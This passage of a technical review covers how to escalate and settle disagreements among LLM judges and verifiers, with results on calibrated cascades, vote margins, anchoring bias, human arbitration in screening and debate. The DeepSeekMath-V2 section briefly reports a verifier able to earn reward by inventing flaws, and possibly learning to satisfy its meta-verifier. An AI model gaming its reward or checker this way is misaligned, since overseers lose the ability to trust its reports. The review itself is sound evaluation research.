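Here $\alpha$ is the disagreement limit and $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration sample was misleading, 10% in the experiments. The guarantee covers the average over all decided pairs, not any single pair or a subgroup such as mathematics questions. It concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong. It also doesn't ensure that the judges will decide many pairs.

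Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, repeating each experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Test set | Target agreement | Pairs decided | Verdicts from GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

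The success rates match the guaranteed 90%. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its own probability was at least 0.9 would have decided 89.6% of the summary pairs but met the target in only 42% of runs.

The cascade's drawback is that it leaves between 37% and 57% of the pairs in each set undecided. Many of these may have no clear answer. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels for ChatArena, an average of 81.5% of people chose the more popular response on the undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the decided ones. An operator who needs a verdict on every pair still has to find another way to judge the undecided ones.

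The cascade's cost also depends on the number of simulated annotators. With five, the ChatArena cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and still decided 60.9% of pairs, so the extra calls added little benefit.

It is also unclear how much simulating people contributes. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence, measured by the model's own probability, differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 0.217. Simulated annotators reduced the gap to 0.095, but giving the examples random labels reduced it to 0.113. Most of the improvement there came from asking the question in several ways.

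The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The 85% target held in about 91% of runs, though the share of pairs decided fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. Moving from chatbot answers to something like proofs would be a much larger change, and the method would give the operator no warning.

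### Two changes to the method

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaced both the confidence score and the calibration rule. To compute the new score, the operator calls the judge twice, once with the two responses in each order, and averages the probabilities it gives to the same response. A judge that favours whichever response comes first might give response A 95% when A is first and 10% when A is second. Each call looks confident, but the average is 52.5%, so the pair falls below the threshold.

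To calibrate the threshold for a 10% error limit, the operator adds 0.1 to a score for each accepted verdict that matches the human label and subtracts 0.9 for each one that doesn't. The operator then picks the most permissive threshold that leaves a score of at least 1. Among 500 accepted verdicts, this allows 49 errors. The upper bound of Jung and colleagues, with a single judge and 90% confidence, would allow about 40.

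SCOPE accepts more verdicts because its guarantee is weaker. Its error limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that any one calibration set leads to a bad threshold. Badshah and colleagues report average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% against the 10% limit. With averages this close, many individual calibrations may well have exceeded the limit. The stricter guarantee is better for someone who calibrates once and uses the same threshold for a year. SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines under the same limit, using four open-weight judges and 1,000 labelled pairs for each calibration.

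In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) challenged the original method's assumption that disagreement with people falls as confidence rises. They found that GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes dropped from one confidence level to the next higher one. They therefore trained a small neural network to turn the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples into a better confidence score. The training penalises the network unless verdicts that people agreed with score higher, by more than a given margin, than verdicts they disagreed with. A wider margin makes the ranking more likely to hold on new data but harder to achieve on the training data, so the method adjusts the margin during training.

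Jin and colleagues report better rankings and more runs that met their targets. But the irregularity they found does not break the original guarantee if the operator fixes the list of thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure. The procedure can then go wrong only by passing the first threshold whose true disagreement rate is too high, and the upper bound limits the chance of that to $\delta$ whatever the shape of the curve. An irregular score mainly reduces coverage, because the search may stop before it reaches lower thresholds that are safe. The remedy also requires many runs of the judge if taken literally. With five annotators and five examples each, the judge has to run once with each of 155 possible sets of examples.

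### A cheap judge first

Li and colleagues tested the simplest cascade at current prices. JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the operator averages its probabilities. If the larger average reaches the threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's output, and its verdict is final. A GPT-6 Astra judgment costs 277 times as much as a JEV judgment.

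The operator chooses the threshold using about 100 labelled items that both judges have already judged. For each candidate threshold, the operator calculates how much accuracy the cascade would lose compared with GPT-6 alone. The safer rule is to take the most permissive threshold for which a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays above −2 percentage points. In simulations, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points on new items in about 5% of draws, compared with 40% to 50% when the rule only required the measured loss to be no more than two points.

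| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

For the first two tests, Li and colleagues used the simpler rule to choose a threshold of 0.9 beforehand. The live test is the strongest evidence, because they fixed the whole procedure before making any calls, used the lower-bound rule, and chose two workloads on which they expected JEV to be weak. The cascade matched GPT-6 but saved only a quarter of the fee. On RewardBench it did better than GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes and JEV was usually unsure when it was wrong.

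The same threshold escalated a quarter of the pairs on one benchmark and nearly two-thirds on the other. When pairs are escalated to a model, the higher rate only costs more. But a team of human reviewers who expected the lower rate would immediately fall behind, so escalation to people needs a limit on volume as well as a threshold.

A threshold that works on mixed data can also fail on part of it. When cases were escalated to GPT-5.6 Sol, the simpler rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

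Li and colleagues set a tolerance for lost accuracy and leave thresholds based on the cost of errors to future work. Their live results allow a rough calculation. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 costs about $3 more per 1,000 pairs and avoids about 25 errors, or 12 cents per error. Moving from 0.9 to the stricter thresholds they actually used costs about $2.25 more and avoids about five errors, or 43 cents each. By the value rule, an operator for whom an error costs 30 cents should have stopped at 0.9. (The second figure rests on a difference of only three pairs.)

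### Comparing triggers

One way to compare triggers is by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 means the trigger separates right from wrong verdicts perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The first three rows below come from Jung and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues.

| Judge | Confidence score | Test | AUROC |
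|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Number the model states | AlpacaEval | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Probability of its answer | AlpacaEval | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | AlpacaEval | 0.723 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probabilities the model states | JudgeBench | 0.907 |
| JEV | Label probabilities | JudgeBench | 0.745 |
| JEV | Label probabilities | Wrong answer written more elaborately | 0.764 |
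| JEV | Label probabilities | Prose without a reference | 0.498 |

The older finding that a model's stated confidence is almost useless doesn't hold for GPT-6, although the tests differ and JudgeBench has more objective answers. The last row matters more for an operator, because on prose without a reference text, JEV agreed with the labels only 53.5% of the time while its confidence averaged 0.91, and no confidence threshold can help in that case.

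Disagreement between the two orders is a useful trigger for escalation with some judges and redundant with others. JEV changed its verdict on 95 pairs, and only 3 of them had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so escalating every pair below 0.9 would have caught the other 92. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of verdict changes occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Averaging the two orders raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 and left JEV's almost unchanged.

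These triggers are meant to catch verdicts that are probably wrong. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, instead looked for posts on which people disagree. They gave one model five instructions, such as to focus on harm, free expression or the law, and had it decide under each one whether to remove a post and explain why. A second program measured how similar the five explanations were. For 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset, the table gives the number in each group and the average disagreement among human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

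| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five verdicts agree | 41 posts, 0.59 | 197 posts, 0.34 |
| Fewer than four agree | 127 posts, 0.81 | 635 posts, 0.73 |

People disagreed most where the five versions gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that such posts involve a conflict of values, because everyone sees the same features but weighs them differently. Using both reasons and verdicts, the method identified the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement at an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 using only the spread of verdicts. The advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same instructions.

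The improvement is real but small. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that a model may invent its explanation after choosing a verdict, and that people may disagree because a post lacks context. A related paper, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), turns the four groups into rules. A post with similar reasons but different verdicts goes to a person, and one where both differ gets more context first. Regardless of these defaults, a post that involves high risk or a legal duty goes to a person.

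Their rule for agreement is harder to defend. They treat posts on which the model versions agree for similar reasons as the easiest to automate, yet people disagreed far more about these posts than about those on which the versions agreed for different reasons. A preliminary check on 600 posts found the same pattern, with disagreement of 0.64 for similar reasons and 0.35 for different ones. Both groups with similar reasons were small, at 41 and 24 posts, but an operator should not automate them on this evidence. In the preliminary check, the method found 84.5% of the high-disagreement posts, but its precision of 40% implies that it flagged about 70% of all posts, which is more than most moderation teams could review.

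Reviewers can agree about a proof or a program and still be wrong, so human disagreement is the wrong target there. Reasoning patterns are better suited to cases where someone with authority must choose between two readings of a rule.

### When unanimous verdicts need checking first

With a larger panel, the natural trigger for escalation is a close vote. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this works. In their model, nine voters each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In the other 10% of cases, a shared failure such as a bad source misleads them, and each errs 80% of the time in one version of the model and 90% in another. A checker that errs 2% of the time replaces the majority verdict on about a quarter of the cases.

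| Error rate after checking | Voters err 80% in a shared failure | Voters err 90% in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check votes of 5–4 and 6–3 | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check the same number at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes beats random checking in the milder version and loses to it in the severe one. The model's formulas show why, if one works out how often the majority is wrong at each margin:

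| Vote | Wrong, 80% version | Wrong, 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When a shared failure misleads almost all the verifiers, their wrong vote is usually unanimous or nearly so. A 6–3 vote then suggests that a few verifiers made ordinary mistakes, so most checks on close votes go to items the majority already got right. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first and 5–4 votes second.

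Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated this result from invented votes and ran no language models. The benefit also depends on the checker avoiding the shared failure. In the 80% version, if the checker is always wrong during shared failures, checking every case raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. The closest real data support checking disputes first. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 36.9% of majority verdicts on disputed items. Another panel might behave differently, and this would not be clear from its votes alone.

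### Why some agreed cases belong in the sample

Escalation triggers based on doubt miss errors that the verifiers make together and with confidence. When JEV's confidence was 1.0, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 judgments. About 50 of those verdicts contradicted the benchmark's label, in some cases because the label was faulty. Escalating all 2,332 judgments to GPT-6 would have corrected almost nothing.

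The value rule, applied one case at a time, would rarely justify checking an agreed verdict. In the running example, where an error costs one dollar, a perfect check on a double accept is worth about a cent. But random checks of agreed verdicts also help the operator judge whether the policy itself is right. They remove the bias that comes from checking only splits, and they can reveal that new work no longer resembles the labelled items used to set a threshold.

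Even a small sample can be useful. A reviewer with time for 100 cases a week might spend 80 on those with the highest expected gain and 20 on unanimous verdicts chosen at random. If 10% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, the first 20 would include at least one error 88% of the time. After five weeks, the reviewer would have found about 10 errors at that rate, but about 24 under the severe version of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model. That is enough to decide whether to review unanimous verdicts first.

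Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling cases at every vote margin and estimating how often the majority and the checker err at each. The operator should also record what fraction of the cases at each margin went to review. If a reviewer sees every split vote but only one in twenty unanimous votes, each error found among the unanimous votes represents about twenty in the full batch.

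## Who or what should have the last word

An adjudicator can have final authority because it is more likely to be right than the verifiers it overrules, or because someone appointed it to end the matter. US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson described the second reason in 1953, when he wrote that his court was infallible only because its decisions were final. He added that a higher court, if there were one, would overturn many of his court's reversals.

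A verifier's accuracy is a reason to believe its verdict, but people can also have reason to act on a verdict because whoever gave it was appointed to decide. Often a decision to act on is all they need. A conference, for example, has to tell authors whether it will publish their paper even if its reviewers never agree. But a proof can still be wrong after an appointed adjudicator accepts it, and marking more accurately than any examiner doesn't give a model the authority to decide which reading of the Thai bar examination's rules applies.

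### Who checks the last checker

If every verdict needs checking, so does every check, and the process has no natural end. More levels of review do not help by themselves. If each reviewer is right on 87% of disputed items and replaces the previous verdict, the final verdict after ten reviewers is still right 87% of the time.

One way to end the chain of escalation is to measure the final adjudicator's accuracy on disputed cases with known answers. Someone must be trusted to produce those answers, but a few hundred carefully checked items can support thousands of later decisions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends such a set of trusted examples. The ten judges in the study had an average error correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they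 came from different providers, so a strong model at the top of the chain may repeat the mistakes of the strong model below it.

Another way is to appoint someone who has to answer for the decision, and to allow appeals. Appeals need more care than they usually get, because they can add more errors than they correct. In the running example, using an independent third verdict to settle splits leaves 21 false accepts and 22 false rejects. Suppose every rejected item is then appealed to a fourth verifier with the same error rates, whose verdict is final. The appeals get 20 of the 22 correct items accepted, but also 36 of the 179 wrong items that had been rejected, so total errors rise from 43 to 59. An appeal therefore has to bring new evidence or go to a better reviewer. Even then, the 21 false accepts remain, because nobody appeals against having their work accepted.

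Escalation can also end in a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. Someone still has to judge whether the test addresses the point in dispute, but that is usually a smaller question than whether the whole work is correct.

### Stronger models

A stronger model is the obvious candidate for the last word. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested one on disputes between cheaper models and people. Three inexpensive open-weight models graded 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems using a reference solution. Human experts had already graded the same proofs from 0 to 7, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass.

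The first row of the table follows from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports for the majority vote.

| Rule | Passed, but the human failed it | Failed, but the human passed it | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges must pass the proof | 107 | 30 | 137 |
| All three must pass it | 45 | 76 | 121 |

If the human grades are correct, unanimity is the cheaper rule whenever the cost ratio is above about 0.74. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would also agree with people more often than the other ways of combining the judges, but the rules tied on the 600 proofs set aside to test this.

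Grayzel then gave 40 of the 121 conflicts to GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, without showing it the human grade or the judges' scores. It agreed with the human 22 times and with the judges 18 times. It agreed with the human on 15 of the 25 proofs that only the judges had passed and on 7 of the 15 that only the human had passed.

The sample included more than half of the conflicts of the first kind but only a fifth of the second. When the results are weighted to match all 121 conflicts, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human about 52% of the time. With only 40 cases, the true figure could easily be 10 or 15 points higher or lower.

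This is close to an even split. If the human grades are right, GPT-5.5 settled the disputes little better than chance, but if many of them are wrong, it may have been correcting them. Only another grader could determine which is true, so the regress arises in practice. Grayzel concludes only that the conflicts are not mostly clear-cut mistakes by the judges.

The scoring scale also created some of the conflicts. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, but 32 of the 45 proofs that they wrongly passed had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge that considered such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6. GPT-5.5 had the same restriction, so when it agreed with the human that such a proof should fail, it gave 0 or 1 and still disagreed about the proof's quality. It also ran inside an agent program instead of through a controlled call. Its reasons often depended on a single convention,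 such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. When a criterion is ambiguous in this way, a ruling on what it means is more useful than a stronger judge.

Operators also can't easily tell in advance which judge is strongest. On 200 of the proofs, the cheap GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundred times the price, agreed 85.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. When Grayzel moved the three cheap judges to a second set of proofs, the best and worst of them changed places, so an operator who had given the last word to the best judge from the first set would have ended up with the weakest of the three on the second.

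Greater accuracy doesn't remove order effects either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate of the eight judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order.

### People as arbiters

Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on human arbitration. In many countries, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader or a group decides. Later diagnoses partly show whether the decision was right.

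*Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reviewed 5,635 split readings that went to a third reader in one English service. The third reader recalled 1,519 women, of whom 128 had cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that groups in a smaller unit met to consider 815 split readings, recalled 312 women and found 40 cancers.

Arbitration is clearly better than recalling everybody or nobody after a split. In Garnett's service, recalling nobody would have missed the 128 cancers, and recalling everybody would have brought back another 4,116 women. But neither audit reports how many of the women sent home had cancer, so we can't work out the arbiters' error rate from them.

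*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, where disputed readings went to consensus meetings. Readers had disagreed on 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, so the disputes were well worth resolving. Another 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. In 117 of these cases, a reader had flagged the woman but the programme had dismissed the concern. Those dismissals were not necessarily all mistakes, since some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time. In another 735 cases, both readers had cleared the woman, so there was no dispute to settle.

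These figures don't suggest that human arbiters are close to infallible. The case for giving them the last word in screening is partly that, unlike a model, they are licensed, their employer can audit them, and the health service answers for their decisions.

### What the arbiter should see

An arbiter who knows the earlier verdicts may follow them instead of judging the case independently. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) measured this among second readers, using records of 1,119,191 women in England. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

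When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. When the first reader cleared her, blinding made almost no difference, so second readers were influenced only by recalls. Most centres sent only disagreements to arbitration, where each extra agreement was therefore a case that no arbiter saw. If blinding explains the whole gap, about 2,200 women in the unblinded group missed arbitration for this reason.

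Blinding may also have made recalls more accurate. Of the women recalled after blinded reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after unblinded reading, and the overall cancer detection rate was about the same. But the centres chose their own procedure, and the first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. First readers decide before second readers do, so other differences between centres must explain part of the result. Cooper and colleagues found a similar fall in recalls at six centres that used both procedures.

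Language models show the same weakness, though not uniformly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how a judge can accidentally see an earlier score, for instance in a tag on a revised draft or a label from a previous stage, and concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Temkit on 12 models, in which favourable or unfavourable earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item. The shift was largest on items the model was unsure about, which is the kind an adjudicator mostly receives.

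The source of the earlier verdict matters too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other LLMs, and varied the source independently of the answer's accuracy. The models gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts. A wrong verdict attributed to an expert could therefore do more damage than the same verdict attributed to a model.

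*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports more mixed results. With a plain prompt, misleading labels hardly moved the judges towards the wrong outcome. Under another prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B followed such labels almost every time, while some other models largely resisted them. Operators have to test their own judge and prompt together to know whether misleading labels will affect the outcome.

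Telling the judge to ignore what it has seen is not a reliable fix. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites findings by Lou and Sun that neither such instructions nor step-by-step reasoning removes the influence of a number in the prompt. The audit therefore changes the system's structure instead of its wording. It also points out that a fixed rule in the software may use the same earlier score as the judge and override the judge's verdict. The judge then appears to have the last word but has no effect on the decision.

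In the running example, an independent third verifier decides 181 of the 208 splits correctly. If it instead saw A's verdict and copied it 20% of the time, it would get about 165 right, adding about 15 errors, because A is right on only half of the splits. Showing both A's and B's verdicts might cancel some of this influence, unless one comes first or sounds more certain.

### Review with the full record

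The reason to show the arbiter the record is that it may contain evidence the arbiter would otherwise miss. For example, the verifier that rejected a program may have found an input that makes the program crash. The arbiter should see that input, even if seeing it makes the arbiter's judgment less independent.

*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of informed review to build a test of more than 1,000 Olympiad problems in science and mathematics. One annotator checked each problem and its solution, and a blinded auditor then assessed them. If the two disagreed about whether the item was valid, or their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, a senior expert read the full annotation history and made a binding decision to keep the original, adopt the auditor's revision or rewrite the item with written reasons.

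It makes sense for the expert to see the history here, because the expert had to repair the item as well as judge it. Chen and colleagues also had senior reviewers re-evaluate a random 5% of the items each week, without knowing who had written the annotations. A decision can thus be binding on the annotators and still be open to audit. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.86 for the correctness of the annotations, but not how often the senior experts were right on the disputes. The kappa is therefore evidence for the process as a whole, but little evidence about its last step.

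The operator can combine blind review with review of the record. The arbiter can first give a verdict without seeing the earlier ones, then read the evidence and arguments with the names, scores and vote counts removed, and then confirm or change its verdict and explain why. By saving both verdicts and comparing them on a set of labelled disputes, the operator can check whether reading the record makes this arbiter more accurate or only more likely to agree with the earlier verdicts.

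### Debate among judges

An operator can let the verifiers argue until they agree instead of appointing an arbiter. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with judges of up to 14 billion parameters, which compared an answer with a reference to decide whether it was correct. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

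| Debate | Accuracy after debate | Strongest member alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
| Best mix of different models | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |

No debate did better than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that started out right can switch to a wrong verdict that another judge states confidently. As with the unblinded second readers, a judge that changes its verdict to match the others removes the disagreement that might have exposed the error.

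Voting barely improved the judges' results. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4.

By contrast, debate improved the evaluation of open-ended answers in ChatEval, a 2024 study by Chan and others that Laddha and colleagues cite. The two results are compatible, because judges of an essay can point out different strengths and weaknesses but have less to add when an answer has to match a reference. Laddha and colleagues tested only one debate method and only small models, so larger judges or another method might do better. Still, for accept-or-reject decisions, a debate takes more calls than a vote, so nobody should rely on it without evidence of a benefit.

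### Finding the disputed point

Most verdicts rest on a series of smaller claims, and the verifiers may agree about nearly all of them. It is often easier to settle the one claim on which they part than to judge the whole work again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Break each verifier's reasons into short claims that someone could check separately.
2. Match the claims that concern the same thing, and go through them in order to the first pair that cannot both be true.
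3. Turn that pair into a neutral question that doesn't mention either verdict.
4. Answer the question by a method that the verifiers' opinions cannot influence, then work out whether the answer changes the verdict.

In *Beyond Answer Voting*, a verifier checks conflicting statements without seeing the vote. One example asks how many bees come back to a hive if 30 leave, 15 return, another 60 leave and then all those still outside return. One solution gives 90 and another 75. Both count the same departures, and they first differ on whether to subtract the 15 bees that had already returned. The neutral question is how many bees are outside after the first return. The answer is 15, so 15 + 60 = 75 bees come back.

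The first conflict is the best place to start because later ones often follow from it. Sometimes the verifier that accepted the work wrote only that every step was valid, so there is no pair of claims to compare. The test then has to establish whether the flaw that the other verifier reported exists and is serious enough to reject the work.

The right test depends on the claim:

| Disputed claim | Test | What can still go wrong |
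|---|---|---|
| The result of a calculation or program | Run code | The test contains the same error as the work |
| What a source states | Retrieve the passage | The passage supports only part of the claim |
| A step in a proof | Prove it formally or find a counterexample | The formal statement differs from the original step |

The first problem was common in the coding study by Hamdi and colleagues. The third is subtler because, although Lean can check the formal proof, a person or model still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the disputed step. If nobody finds a proof or a counterexample, the step remains unresolved.

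A test that refutes a reported flaw removes that reason for rejecting the work, but the work may still contain errors that neither verifier noticed.

### Two systems that look for the point of divergence

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor to choose among several models' solutions to a problem. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each split, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better support.

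AgentAuditor was correct about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote across four ways of organising the models and four sets of questions. It used 973 tokens (units of text) per question, while a judge that read the full solutions used 1,762.

The improvement came from questions on which the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary judge. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer in 97.3% of cases. At those rates, auditing gets more answers right than voting unless correct majorities outnumber the recoverable mistakes by more than 24 to 1. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, the recovery rates were 81.8% for AgentAuditor and 72.7% for the judge. Those percentages match nine and eight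 questions out of eleven, so the difference may be a single question.

AgentAuditor still relies on a model's opinion, but about a smaller question. The auditor also receives a record of which models support each branch. Yang and colleagues found that this could draw it towards the majority, so they trained it on examples in which an answer's popularity was no guide to its correctness. The gains shrink as the models improve. On GSM8K they were between 3.3 and 4.1 points with a small Llama model and between 0.4 and 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority vote was already right about 93% of the time. The auditor also has no branch to examine when every solution makes the same mistake.

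The system in *Beyond Answer Voting* is more cautious. It starts with three solutions and their majority answer, then maps the claims in each solution and how they support one another. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, checks up to three conflicts. The system reconsiders the answer only if the larger model refutes a claim that the majority answer depends on. The solver then uses the evidence to write one new solution.

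| Solver | Majority vote | After checking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.09% | 72.74% | 63 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.17% | 66.58% | 38 | 7 |

These gains are small, given 4,868 questions per solver. With Qwen, 442 of the wrong majority answers had a correct rival among the three solutions, and the system corrected 60 of them. When the researchers replayed the Qwen results and adopted the answer that the checked claim favoured, without a new solution, the system corrected more answers (85) but also spoiled more (54). A verdict on one claim is therefore better used as evidence for reconsidering the answer than as the final decision.

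It is unclear how much the map of claims contributes. On a subset of 160 questions, the full system got 118 right, a version without the map got 117, and the majority vote got 116. The checking model was also several times larger than the solvers, so some of the gain may come from its greater knowledge rather than its focus on disputed claims. Neither system settled disputes by running code, retrieving sources or using formal proofs, so their results support narrowing the question to the disputed claims but don't show how much an independent test would add.

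### Checking the reported flaw

A rejection is easier to verify than an acceptance if it names a specific flaw. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this to label proofs for training a model. They noticed that a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they also trained a model to do *meta-verification*, which checks whether the reported problem exists and justifies the score.

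The labelling procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the proof $n$ separate times, each time giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. Each analysis that reports a problem receives $m$ meta-verifications. It counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, it gets 1. Otherwise the team discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

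Suppose there are eight analyses and $k$ is set to 1. If seven score the proof 1 and one scores it 0, a majority vote would accept the proof, but under this procedure a single confirmed flaw outweighs the seven clean reports. This is sensible because seven reviewers can all miss a real gap. If five analyses score the proof 1, two score it 0.5 and one scores it 0, and the checks confirm the minor errors but not the fatal flaw, the case remains unresolved.

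The second check is essential because running many analyses produces many false alarms. If each analysis wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of correct proofs, and they err independently, eight analyses will raise at least one false alarm about 57% of the time. If a majority of three meta-verifications must then confirm each alarm, and each has a 20% chance of confirming an invented flaw, the chance that at least one false alarm survives falls to about 8%.

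If no analysis reports a proof's flaw, meta-verification cannot help, and the proof receives a 1. Discarding unresolved proofs also has a drawback, because it removes some of the hardest cases from the data used to train the next verifier.

Shao and colleagues relied on people to end the regress of verifiers checking verifiers. Mathematical experts scored the proofs used to train the first verifier and the analyses used to train the meta-verifier. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team reports that quality checks showed these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but gives no figure. Such outside checks matter because the meta-verifier both scored the verifier's analyses and supplied part of the reward used to train the verifier. The average score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after training, which may partly reflect the verifier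 learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

For the competition results, experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs and credited the model with five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for the problems it fully solved had also passed all 64 of the model's own verification attempts, but it took the experts' assessment to show that those passes could be trusted.
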